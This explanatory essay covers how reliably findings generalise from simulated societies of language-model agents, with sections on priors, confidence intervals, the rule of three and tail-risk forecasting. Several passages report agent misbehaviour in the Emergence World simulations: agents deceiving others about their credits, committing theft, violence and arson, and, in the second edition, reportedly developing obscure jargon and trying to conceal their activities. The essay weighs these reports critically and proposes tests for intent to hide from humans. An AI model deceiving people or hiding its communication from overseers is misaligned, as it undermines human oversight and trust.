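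Some of these verdicts are uncertain. The audit used six language models to classify whether the instructions steered the agents, and their results varied widely, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72 per cent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27 per cent. The audit counted a violation when at least three models flagged a study, so a stricter or looser rule would have changed the totals.

The audit also reran five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed:

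| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreading among agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | "Balanced" groups fell from 61% to 34% |
| A message passed along a chain of 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The meaning drifted faster |
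| Agents following the crowd | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents switched answers less often |
| A growing network of friends | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents still became far more popular than the rest |

A group of three is balanced if nobody in it has two friends who are each other's enemies. Sociologists have long suspected that people avoid unbalanced groups. The agents in the original experiment often named this theory in their reasoning, but when they had to work out the relationships for themselves, they tended to stay friends with two people who were enemies.

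The audit's summary, that collective effects often vanish or reverse under better conditions, slightly overstates the result of the fake news experiment, in which a third of the agents still believed the story. But the results refute the assumption that an effect found with one set of instructions will survive a modest change to them. They also suggest narrower claims that are still true, such as "agents told to show confirmation bias are more likely to believe fake news".

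The 91.1 per cent is not the share of findings that are false. The network experiment broke three of the six principles, but its main result held up in the rerun, though that used 300 agents instead of 2,500. The five reruns cannot establish the true share either, because the auditors chose experiments that had public code and had already broken the rule on control or the one on awareness. A random sample of the 576 might have held up better.

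The audit covers claims about human society and exempts studies concerned only with how a population of AI agents will behave. Its results therefore don't undermine, for example, the finding that Llama agents struggle to agree in large groups. An instruction to hold back would ruin an experiment on whether people are naturally restrained, but in the designer's system it is part of the product. The designer still needs to include the instruction in the claim, because the agents may stop cooperating if a customer deletes it.

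### The town that died in four days

All ten agents in Emergence World's Grok town were dead within four days, and people tend to remember cases like this. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's simulation produced a largely stable democracy with no crime, while Grok's ended in 183 crimes and extinction. Readers might naturally conclude that Claude is safe in groups and Grok is dangerous.

The Grok town shows that such a collapse is possible even when the rules explicitly ban theft, violence and arson, and the agents can propose laws and vote on them. This one run is enough to refute the claim that bans and a town hall always keep a society of agents alive.

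To judge how likely a collapse is, a reader needs to know how many runs there were and how many ended in collapse. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", according to both their paper and their company's blog post, but neither gives a number in its account of the study. Both present one representative run for each town and say that the broad outcome was consistent across runs, although the figures varied.

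The strength of a comparison between Grok and Claude towns depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose that every Grok town collapsed and every Claude town survived. With three towns of each, randomly shuffling the six outcomes between the two models would produce a split this clean one time in ten. With five of each, it would happen once in 126 shuffles. Only one run of each has been published, and with one of each, any difference in outcome is a clean split, so the comparison can't rule out chance.

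Akkil and colleagues accept this limit. They describe their observations as illustrations and make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They also note that they used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and that every town had ten agents, so the study contains no evidence about larger populations.

Their blog post makes stronger claims, although it too disclaims causal conclusions. It proposes that coordination in societies of agents either emerges fully or collapses into total dysfunction, with no gradual decline. The town with a mixture of models, from the same study, is a counterexample, because seven of its ten agents died but the other three survived to the end. The blog post also infers a fundamental trade-off between creativity and stability from the Gemini town, which had the richest conversations and the most crimes (683). However, the Claude agents committed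 no crimes and published nearly as many blog and billboard posts as the Gemini agents (249 compared with 281). The number of posts is a crude measure of creativity, but this comparison is reason enough to doubt a trade-off inferred from one town.

The blog post's most widely applicable lesson is that safe agents can pick up bad habits from others. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but some were recorded in the mixed town. According to the paper's breakdown, the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. So only one of the twelve Claude agents across both towns broke the rules. If that agent would have done so in either town, there was still a one in six chance that it would be one of the two in the mixed town. Kade's violations refute the claim that Claude agents never commit crimes in this simulation, but they are weak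 evidence that Kade learned the behaviour from other agents.

Even the Claude town's clean record depends on what counts as an offence. Akkil and colleagues counted punches, thefts and arson as crimes, and the town had none. They separately confirmed 18 cases there, more than in any other town, in which an agent deceived others about its resources, typically by begging for credits and claiming to have none when the ledger showed that it had some. These cases disprove the claim that the run was free of wrongdoing, though not the claim that it was free of crime.

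The counts call for caution because the blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, whereas the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

### A second edition that was not a repeat

Emergence AI, the company behind the experiment, ran a second edition in the summer of 2026. According to Journal du Net's interview with its chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), the company kept the same characters and roles but added more models and subjected the towns to unexpected shocks. It also replaced some of the original models with newer ones.

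A second town of Grok agents also died on the fourth day. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, its agents ran out of energy because they had failed to cooperate, whereas Akkil and colleagues had described violence and arson in the first town. The broad claim that Grok towns die early therefore has some support from a second set of conditions, but the explanation that they die of violence does not. Somebody who now says that Grok agents are "bad at living together" has a description that covers both cases, but by Lakatos's standard they should also predict something that neither town has already shown.

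Reports of the second edition also differ on what happened. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical domains and reports the researchers' statement that agents developed a hard-to-understand language and tried to conceal their activities. The headline of Fernández de Lis (2026), *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, makes the stronger claim that the agents invented the language to keep humans out.

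The Insider, a Russian news site that read the full report, gives a more cautious account in *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*. It describes eight worlds, seven that each used one developer's models and one that used a mixture. According to the article, other language models, not people, rated 40 per cent of messages in the Gemini world, 35 per cent in OpenAI's and 30 per cent in Claude's as unclear. The researchers noted that shared jargon does not by itself show an intention to hide anything. For instance, one Claude agent wrote about a paper that had eaten "three cold hands", which apparently meant that the paper had become more accurate after three independent reviews.

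The messages are a possible counterexample to the claim that anyone with the complete logs can follow what a group of agents is doing. To confirm this, the company could give a random sample of the messages to engineers who had not seen the experiment and ask them what each one meant. A different test would be needed to show that the agents meant to prevent people from understanding them. For example, the company could tell some groups that humans were reading their messages and others that nobody was, then compare how obscure their language became.

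## Choosing a prior for a size that has not been tested

A counterexample can overturn a claim about groups of eight, but the designer has no runs with 10,000 agents. So far the designer has assumed a 50% chance that both sizes have the same success rate, and no number of runs at N = 8 can change that probability. The forecast depends on this assumption, so the designer needs a reason for it.

### One system, several base rates

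Other people's systems are the obvious place to look. If the designer knew how often populations of agents stop behaving well as they grow, that share could serve as the prior. Statisticians call the set of cases behind such a share a *reference class*, and every system belongs to many of them. Suppose the designer's agents run on Llama 3.1:

| Reference class | What happened in larger groups | Share that got worse |
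|---|---|---|
| Same model: Llama 3.1 in the naming game | Agreement became unreliable for 2 of 11 word pairs | 18% |
| Same size: very large populations in the naming game, all four models | The same 2 cases, out of 44 combinations of model and word pair | 5% |
| Same kind of game: public-spirited strategies for sharing a resource | One of three models' strategies did much worse | 33% |
| All systems of agents that anyone has deployed | Nobody has counted | Unknown |

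The first two rows come from Flint and colleagues and the third from Willis and colleagues, whose larger groups had only 64 players. Another game would change the figures. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most of the open models could reach consensus only when the agents could communicate globally. With only local communication, the largest group of agreeing agents was usually no bigger than random choice would produce, and sometimes smaller. That experiment compared kinds of communication, so the designer could argue for or against including it in a class of systems that got worse with size.

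This is the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects people who treat probability as a personal opinion rather than a frequency, because they still have to decide which frequencies should shape that opinion. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of trouble is 18 per cent given one description of the system and 5 per cent given another, and the two figures don't conflict. But Hájek accepts that people still have to choose which one to act on.

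The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics doesn't help much here, because "same model" and "same game" overlap without either being narrower than the other. The class of groups of 10,000 Llama 3.1 agents sharing this service is narrower than both, but it has no members yet.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many forecasts at once, although they can't solve it for a single case. Unlike the designer, who has only one release to forecast, a company that hosts thousands of agent systems could check whether its forecasts come true at the right rate for each model, each task and each size, and correct them where they don't.

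### Why ignorance does not fix a prior

The designer could ignore other systems and treat every possible critical size as equally likely, but there is more than one way to do this. Suppose the designer is sure that a critical size exists between 1 and a million agents. The chance that it lies below 10,000 is 1 per cent if every number of agents is equally likely, but 67 per cent if every tenfold range is equally likely, so that the prior is flat in log N rather than in N.

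*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) discusses a well-known puzzle of the same kind. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and so with faces of up to 4 square metres. Someone who spreads probability evenly over side length will give a one in two chance that the next cube's sides are at most 1 metre long. Someone who spreads it evenly over face area will give a one in four chance that the cube's faces are at most 1 square metre, even though a cube meets one condition exactly when it meets the other. No single probability distribution can be even over both length and area.

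There are some reasons to prefer a prior that is flat in log N. If trouble arises when pairs of agents get in each other's way, the designer might want to count pairs instead of agents. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of N, so a prior that is flat in N is far from flat in the number of pairs, while one that is flat in log N is very nearly flat in the logarithm of the number of pairs. Critical sizes in experiments have also ranged from tens of agents to more than a thousand. But these are facts about how groups work, so a designer who relies on them is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

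### A worked example

Suppose the designer gives a probability of 0.5 to "no critical size", much as Haldane reserved some probability for a rule without exceptions. The designer spreads the other 0.5 evenly over log N, for N from 1 to a million. That range contains six tenfold steps, so each gets about 0.083.

The designer then runs groups of up to 100 agents and sees no change, which rules out a critical size in the first two steps. The remaining probability is 0.5 for no critical size and 0.333 for the other four steps, or 0.833 in total. The two steps between 100 and 10,000 account for 0.167, so the chance of a change in that range is 0.167/0.833 = 0.20. The probability of no critical size rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.833 = 0.60.

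If the designer had stopped the range at 10,000 instead of a million, each step would have started with a probability of 0.125, and the same test results would have given a 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 chance of a change between 100 and 10,000.

Extending the range to an upper limit of a billion lowers the chance to 0.125. A designer who takes more care to allow for very large critical sizes therefore becomes less worried about 10,000 agents. With no upper limit, the chance would fall to zero, because an even spread over infinitely many steps gives each step zero probability.

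With a prior that is flat in N, the chance of a change depends even more on the upper limit. The chance of a change between 100 and 10,000 agents is about 0.5 per cent if the limit is a million, and about 50 per cent if it is 10,000.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has shown that half of such systems lack a critical size, or that the critical sizes of the rest are spread evenly over log N. The calculation also assumes that a test with 100 agents would certainly reveal any critical size below 100. It still shows how much of the forecast depends on choices that the designer might have made without noticing.

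### Learning the spread from systems already studied

A *hierarchical model* replaces some of these choices with data. It treats each system's critical size as a draw from a wider distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from systems that researchers have already studied. The estimated distribution then serves as the prior for the next system.

Hierarchical models also offer a compromise between narrow and broad reference classes. Bradley describes a family of priors in which, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of another success is

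(γλ + *s*)/(λ + *n*).

Here γ is the starting estimate, and λ is the number of trials it counts as. The formula also works for failures. For a new word pair in the naming game, γ could be the failure rate across all four models, 2/44. With λ = 10, the estimate for Llama is 12 per cent, between its own 18 per cent and the overall 5 per cent. For GPT-4o, which had no failures in 11 pairs, the estimate is 2 per cent rather than zero. A full hierarchical model would estimate λ from how much the models differ, though four models are too few to do this well. If they differed a lot, λ would be small and each model's own record would have more weight.

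There are even fewer estimates of critical sizes. The three limits that De Marzo and colleagues estimated for quick unanimity (about 30, 80 and 1,000 agents) have a geometric mean of about 130. For a fourth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they could say only that the limit was above 1,000. Leaving Claude out or entering its limit as exactly 1,000 would bias the estimate downwards. If its true limit were 10,000, the geometric mean of all four would be about 390, and if it were a million, about 1,250. A good hierarchical model would include Claude's limit only as a value above 1,000, and its forecast would be less precise as a result.

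The systems researchers study are also a selected group. De Marzo and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of their analysis of group size because it was expensive to run, although it had reached full agreement in every simulation with 50 agents. Their analysis therefore probably omits one of the higher limits on group size. Flint and colleagues chose word pairs that earlier work had identified as especially sensitive to bias, so results might differ for other words.

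Selective publication can greatly distort the record. Suppose 20 per cent of systems change for the worse before they reach 10,000 agents. If researchers publish every such case but only a quarter of the cases in which nothing happens, half of the published systems will show a change. A hierarchical model fitted to those systems would put the rate at about 50 per cent, and adding more papers selected in the same way would only narrow the uncertainty around that wrong figure. A designer who knew that changes were four times as likely to be published could divide the published odds of 1 to 1 by four, giving 1 to 4, or the true rate of 20 per cent, but usually nobody knows that ratio. Companies may create the opposite bias, because a firm whose agents collapse in testing can fix or abandon the system without telling anyone.

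Even an unbiased record would help the designer only if the service resembled the systems that the record covers. Most of the figures above come from games in which agents try to agree, whereas the designer's agents have to share.

### A range of priors

Some statisticians and philosophers conclude that the designer shouldn't pick a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the alternative as a committee. Each member has an ordinary prior compatible with the evidence and updates it in the usual way. The designer's opinion is the whole set of the members' probabilities.

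Daniel Ellsberg's urn puzzle shows the appeal of this. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue can justify both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. But both make sense to someone who knows that the chance of red is one third, puts the chance of blue anywhere from zero to two thirds, and prefers known odds. The designer's forecast for another group of eight is like the bet on red, while the forecast for 10,000 agents is like the bet on blue. Quoting both as single percentages hides this difference.

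The statistician Peter Walley developed a version for cases in which people don't know what outcomes are possible. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, he uses the example of drawing marbles from a bag whose contents are unknown, and argues that a forecast shouldn't depend on how someone lists the outcomes. A designer who lists "cooperate" and "collapse" might start at one half for each, while one who lists "cooperate", "overload", "split into factions" and "swing back and forth" might start at one quarter for "cooperate", with no more information. Walley's method allows every value of γ between 0 and 1 and limits only λ. After *s* successes in *n* runs, the probability of another success ranges from *s*/(*n* + λ) to (*s* + λ)/(*n* + λ), however many outcomes are on the list.

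With λ limited to 2, the designer's 100 successes give a range of 98 to 100 per cent for the next group of eight. For 10,000 agents, with no runs, the range is 0 to 100 per cent. One successful run at that size would narrow it to between 33 and 100 per cent, and ten to between 83 and 100 per cent.

### Can a wide range learn, or guide a decision?

The limit on λ is essential because without it the committee's range would remain 0 to 100 per cent whatever happened. For example, after 100 successes in 100 runs, a member who started with γ = 0.01 and λ = 10,000 would put the chance of another at only 2 per cent, and members with a higher λ would change their estimates even less. Philosophers call this failure to learn *belief inertia*. Statisticians have the same problem. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that they can't learn anything from data, however strong, if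 they use a standard rule for updating ranges and start without prior information.

Some defenders of ranges proposed dismissing members with extreme starting estimates. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* presses the objection further, and Bradley credits Vallinder with the point that this remedy is not enough, because a member can start at one half and still be almost immovable. Bradley instead proposes limiting how stubborn members can be, as Walley did, and suggests that the limit should reflect how much risk of error a person will accept. This restores learning, but people with different limits will learn at different speeds. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, also worries that inertia could make someone's final opinion depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after seeing the evidence, even though the order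 seems irrelevant.

A second objection is that a wide range can't guide a decision. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The first loses 10 if the event happens and wins 15 otherwise, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so a rule based on this range might permit someone to refuse both. Yet anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, though critics say those rules lead to odd choices in other cases.

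The designer can often avoid this difficulty, because a decision needs only a comparison with a threshold. Suppose three committee members give "no critical size" a prior of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and spread the rest over log N up to a million as before. The table shows the chance each would give to a change by 10,000 agents:

| Largest group tested without a change | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
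|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 54% | 28% | 5% |
| 100 agents | 43% | 20% | 3% |
| 1,000 agents | 27% | 11% | 2% |
| 3,000 agents | 16% | 6% | 1% |

If a collapse would cost 99 times as much as a successful release would earn, releasing the system is worthwhile only when the chance of collapse is below 1 per cent. After the test with 100 agents, every member puts the chance higher than that, so they agree to wait. If a collapse would cost only four times as much, the threshold is 20 per cent and the members disagree. If a test with 3,000 agents then showed no change, they would all favour release, because even the most worried member would put the chance at 16 per cent. A designer who used only the middle prior would have put the chance at exactly 20 per cent after the test with 100 agents, and would not have seen that reasonable people might put it much higher or lower.

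The three members all still assume that critical sizes are spread evenly over log N up to a million. A committee that also disagreed about the upper limit would have a wider range, and might need a larger test to reach agreement.

### Three priors and a way to score them

People who rely on a track record would base their prior on other systems, preferably using a hierarchical model that accounts for selective publication. But the record is short and mostly covers other tasks.

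A prior based on mechanism would start from measurements. In the majority-following calculation, a majority can disappear as the group grows only if β falls below 1, which happened in three of the six models that Itkin measured. A prior of one half would therefore be defensible for an unmeasured model of this kind, but a single agent's responses to long lists can quickly move it close to 0 or 1. The prior should also leave some probability for pathways that the calculation omits and for errors in the predicted size. Elsewhere in the study, Itkin calculated the population size at which a simplified forecast for DeepSeek agents would stop becoming more accurate. Using the same measurements, one method gave 29 agents and another gave about 140. The prior should therefore spread its probability over a range of sizes around the predicted one.

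The most cautious people would keep a substantial chance of change at every size beyond the largest test. The lattices with enormous thresholds support their refusal to name a size above which no change can occur. But these people can't express their caution by spreading an even prior over ever larger sizes, because that would make them confident that no change occurs by 10,000 agents. They need either a range of priors or one that puts more weight on the sizes just above those already tested.

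Scoring forecasts could show which approach works best. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters each apply one probability from the table's second row (3, 20 or 43 per cent) to every system, and 20 of 100 systems change by the time they reach 10,000 agents. Their average scores are 0.19, 0.16 and 0.21 respectively, so the 20 per cent forecast scores best.

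One release would not be enough to show that 20 per cent is a better forecast than 3 per cent. Four times out of five the system would not change, and the forecaster who said 3 per cent would have the best score. With ten systems, the 20 per cent forecast would beat the 3 per cent forecast only 62 per cent of the time. With 50 systems, it would win about 95 per cent of the time.

People who can tell systems apart also score better. Suppose someone who has measured the agents' responses gives 20 of the 100 systems an 80 per cent chance of changing and the rest a 5 per cent chance. If 16 of the first group and 4 of the second change, the forecaster scores 0.07, which is better than the 0.16 for saying 20 per cent every time. If knowledge of mechanism is as useful as its defenders believe, it should improve scores by a similar amount.

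Ranges are harder to score than single probabilities, because a forecast of 0 to 100 per cent can never be wrong. One option is to use the ends of the range as prices. A committee with a range of 3 to 43 per cent would pay up to 3 pence for a ticket worth a pound if the system changes, and sell one for 43 pence or more. Over many systems, its trades would show whether its ranges were too narrow. A committee that always gave a range of 0 to 100 per cent would hardly ever trade.

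A forecasting contest is convincing only if everyone can see that the forecasts came before the results. Itkin registered three predictions about how the errors of simplified forecasts would depend on what agents see, and all three held in 12 of 13 sets of measurements, covering models from five companies. But Itkin saved each prediction in the project's own repository together with its result, and acknowledges that the repository's history can't show which came first. An outside archive now holds copies, but this establishes only when they were deposited. For the next contest, the organisers could collect a probability for each system before anyone runs it above 100 agents, and publish all of them, including those for systems in which nothing happened.

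## How wide the interval should be

Suppose the designer runs a trial with 1,000 agents, and at the busiest moment 600 of them hold back. If the agents chose independently, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying share runs from 57 to 63 per cent. If they influenced one another, that range is too narrow, and the designer can't tell by how much from this one trial.

### Counting observations

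*Effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. If any two of *n* agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. With *k* independent choices, each with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/*k*. With *n* choices that have pairwise correlation ρ, each pair also contributes a covariance, so the average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

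With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 10, so the designer's interval should run from roughly 30 to 90 per cent. Increasing the number of agents to a million would barely narrow it.

The designer can detect the correlation only by comparing runs. If an early rumour made every agent in a run a little more cautious, their 1,000 choices would look just like independent choices by cautious agents. If the agents were independent, the share holding back would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation is ten times that, the variance is 100 times as large, and 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

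For a collective outcome, such as whether the service stalled, each run is one observation, whether it has eight agents or 10,000.

### Parallel histories of a music market

Real markets have only one history, so nobody can see how differently they might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of one market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In this experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, which saw no information about other people's choices. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

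The researchers did this twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, they showed the songs in random order. In the second, they sorted the songs by downloads in the eight worlds, which made popularity much more noticeable.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in all 28 pairs of worlds and averaged the differences. They also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times to see how much two groups of 700 would differ by chance. In both experiments, the worlds differed more than the halves did, and the gap was larger when the songs were sorted by popularity. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

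An analyst with data from only one world of the first experiment would have had about 830 downloads. For a song with 5 per cent of them, the standard formula gives an interval of about 3.5 to 6.5 per cent. That interval treats the downloads as independent and does not account for how differently another world might have turned out.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for 13 language models. For each model, they created one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all the models. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. It chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In the influence worlds, agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had. Half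 of these worlds listed the songs in random order and half listed them by popularity.

When songs were sorted by popularity, the differences between worlds were on average 8.6 times as large as those between independent groups of the same size. Squaring that ratio gives a variance about 74 times as large, so a world of 720 agents gave about as much information as ten independent agents. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The conversion is rough because the ratio is an average over many songs and models.

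The outcome depended a lot on which agents chose first. In the worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among all later agents, so a longer run would mostly have repeated the first 30 agents' choices. Yet the overall shares had a correlation of only 0.118 with those in the independent world. For GPT-5, the two correlations were 0.889 and 0.815.

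In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads followed the independent group's preferences more closely in the second half than in the first. The language models showed no consistent shift of this kind when songs were sorted by popularity. Hashemi and colleagues caution that people heard the songs while the agents only read lyrics, so the difference may not be due to the participants alone. More capable models also herded less, and all 13 models are weaker than today's best.

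Hashemi and colleagues had 384 pairs of figures for a correlation, from forty-eight songs in each of eight worlds, but chose not to run the usual significance test on them. The songs in one world compete for the same recommendations and share one history, so treating the pairs as 384 independent observations would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

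The record of a service that has never stalled has no variation from which to calculate an interval, but it still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate that would give such a record a 5 per cent chance. Setting e<sup>−*np*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

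Doctors call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it for more than 30 cases.

By this rule, 300 clean runs would lower the designer's bound from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the designer would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would take nearly seven months if each lasted ten minutes and they ran one after another. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

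The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the designer does the 300 runs in 30 daily batches of ten, and a bad update to the model would make every run in that day's batch fail. The designer then has 30 observations of whether the day's model works, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

Making rare failures more common can sometimes reduce the number of trials needed to learn about them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered language models' internal activity so that they gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer to correct for this. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, it counted as a hundredth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

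Whole runs are harder to correct in this way, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. If eight agents each make 100 decisions, the run's weight is the product of 800 weights. If each of these typically varies by 10 per cent, the variation compounds, and 2,900 weighted runs may provide no more information than one ordinary run. The designer would do better to alter only the few decisions most likely to start a failure.

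The rule of three can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the service stalls if any one of five components fails, and each component has passed 300 independent tests. Adding up five bounds of 1 per cent gives a 5 per cent risk. But if the five failure rates added up to 5 per cent, the chance of 1,500 clean tests would be about 3 in 10 million. The correct 95 per cent bound for the total is 1 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism can compound in this way, and also warns about decision makers who mix such bounds with other kinds of estimate when they compare medical treatments.

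*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later prediction or decision. It recommends using the whole posterior distribution, with a prior based on all the available information. This is good advice for comparing options, because using upper bounds as estimates favours whichever option has been tested most. The bound is still useful for checking whether a record is long enough to support a claim of safety.

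### Averages that describe no run

When agents strongly follow the majority, either 98 per cent or only 2 per cent of them can end up holding back. Suppose 20 runs start from an even split and ten end at each of these levels. The average is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27 to 73 per cent, but no run ended in that range. With 2,000 runs split the same way, the interval would shrink to between 48 and 52 per cent and look very precise, but it would describe individual runs no better.

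The range 27 to 73 per cent also happens to be a standard interval for the probability that a run ends well, given ten successes in 20 runs. The designer should report this probability together with the two possible endings. A customer who reads only that "50 per cent of agents hold back" might plan for a half-loaded service, which neither ending produces.

Averages are also misleading when most of the expected cost comes from rare disasters. Suppose 999 runs in 1,000 cost about £100 in delays, and the other costs £10 million. The true average is about £10,100 per run. A designer who does 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster, and would then report a very narrow interval around £100, which is about a hundredth of the true average.

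The small differences between ordinary runs contain no information about the disaster, so it is better to estimate its probability and cost separately. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a disaster allow a probability of up to 3 per cent. If the designer knows from contracts that a long stall would cost £10 million in compensation, the expected cost could be as high as £300,000 per run. This is 30 times the true figure, but unlike an estimate of £100, it gives the designer a good reason to keep testing.

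### Adding the differences between settings

More runs reduce *sampling error*, which comes from seeing only some of the runs a system could produce, but they do not reduce *extrapolation error*, which comes from differences between the system tested and the system in use. The designer can estimate part of the extrapolation error by testing in several settings.

Suppose the designer tests 100 agents on five customers' workloads, with 20 runs per customer, and records peak demand as a percentage of the service's capacity. The five averages are 58, 62, 66, 70 and 74, and runs for the same customer have a standard deviation of 5 points. Treating the 100 runs as independent draws would give an average of 66 with a confidence interval from 64.5 to 67.5.

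To predict one run for a sixth customer, the designer has to add three variances:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between customers | 38.75 |
| Differences between runs for one customer | 25.00 |
| Error in the overall average, estimated from five customers | 8.00 |
| Total | 71.75 |

The five customer averages have a variance of 40. Chance variation between runs accounts for 1.25 of this (25/20), which leaves 38.75 for real differences between customers. A prediction for a single run with a new customer must also include the variance between runs, which is 25, and the error in the overall average, which is 8 (40/5). The total is 71.75, and its square root is about 8.5 points. Because the differences are estimated from only five customers, the designer should multiply this by 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96. The 95 per cent prediction interval is therefore about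 42 to 90 per cent of capacity, nearly 16 times as wide as the original interval.

Thousands more runs for the same five customers would leave the prediction interval almost unchanged. If the designer instead spread the original 100 runs over ten customers, and these differed from one another about as much as the five did, the interval would narrow to about 47 to 85 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the next customer comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but a system of 10,000 agents does not come from a population of 100-agent systems. Even if the designer adds a trend from tests at several sizes, the variance measured in those tests will not include a sudden change at a larger size, such as the system running out of identification numbers.

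The designer can state the risk of a change in kind separately from the interval. With the middle prior in the earlier example, tests with up to 100 agents left a 20 per cent chance of a critical size below 10,000. Suppose a 95 per cent prediction interval for peak demand is valid as long as no such change occurs. The interval then has at least a 76 per cent chance of containing the result (80 per cent of 95). The designer would have to be certain that no such change occurs to call it a 95 per cent interval for the large system.

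### Forecasting the worst case from the tail

The rule of three uses only the fact that a test succeeded, but a test can also show how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. For each test query, they estimate the probability of an undesirable response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be one in a million for a query the model has refused every time.

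The method uses only the ten riskiest queries. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores fall close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. A straight line means that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Here it shrinks by a third each time, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 1.7 per cent chance of a harmful response, compared with 0.01 per cent for the riskiest of the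 first 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sizes. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. It fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

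These are useful results for a method that can warn of a failure before anyone has seen one. But the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas popular chatbots answer billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that users may change what they ask once they learn what a model can do.

### When agents write each other's inputs

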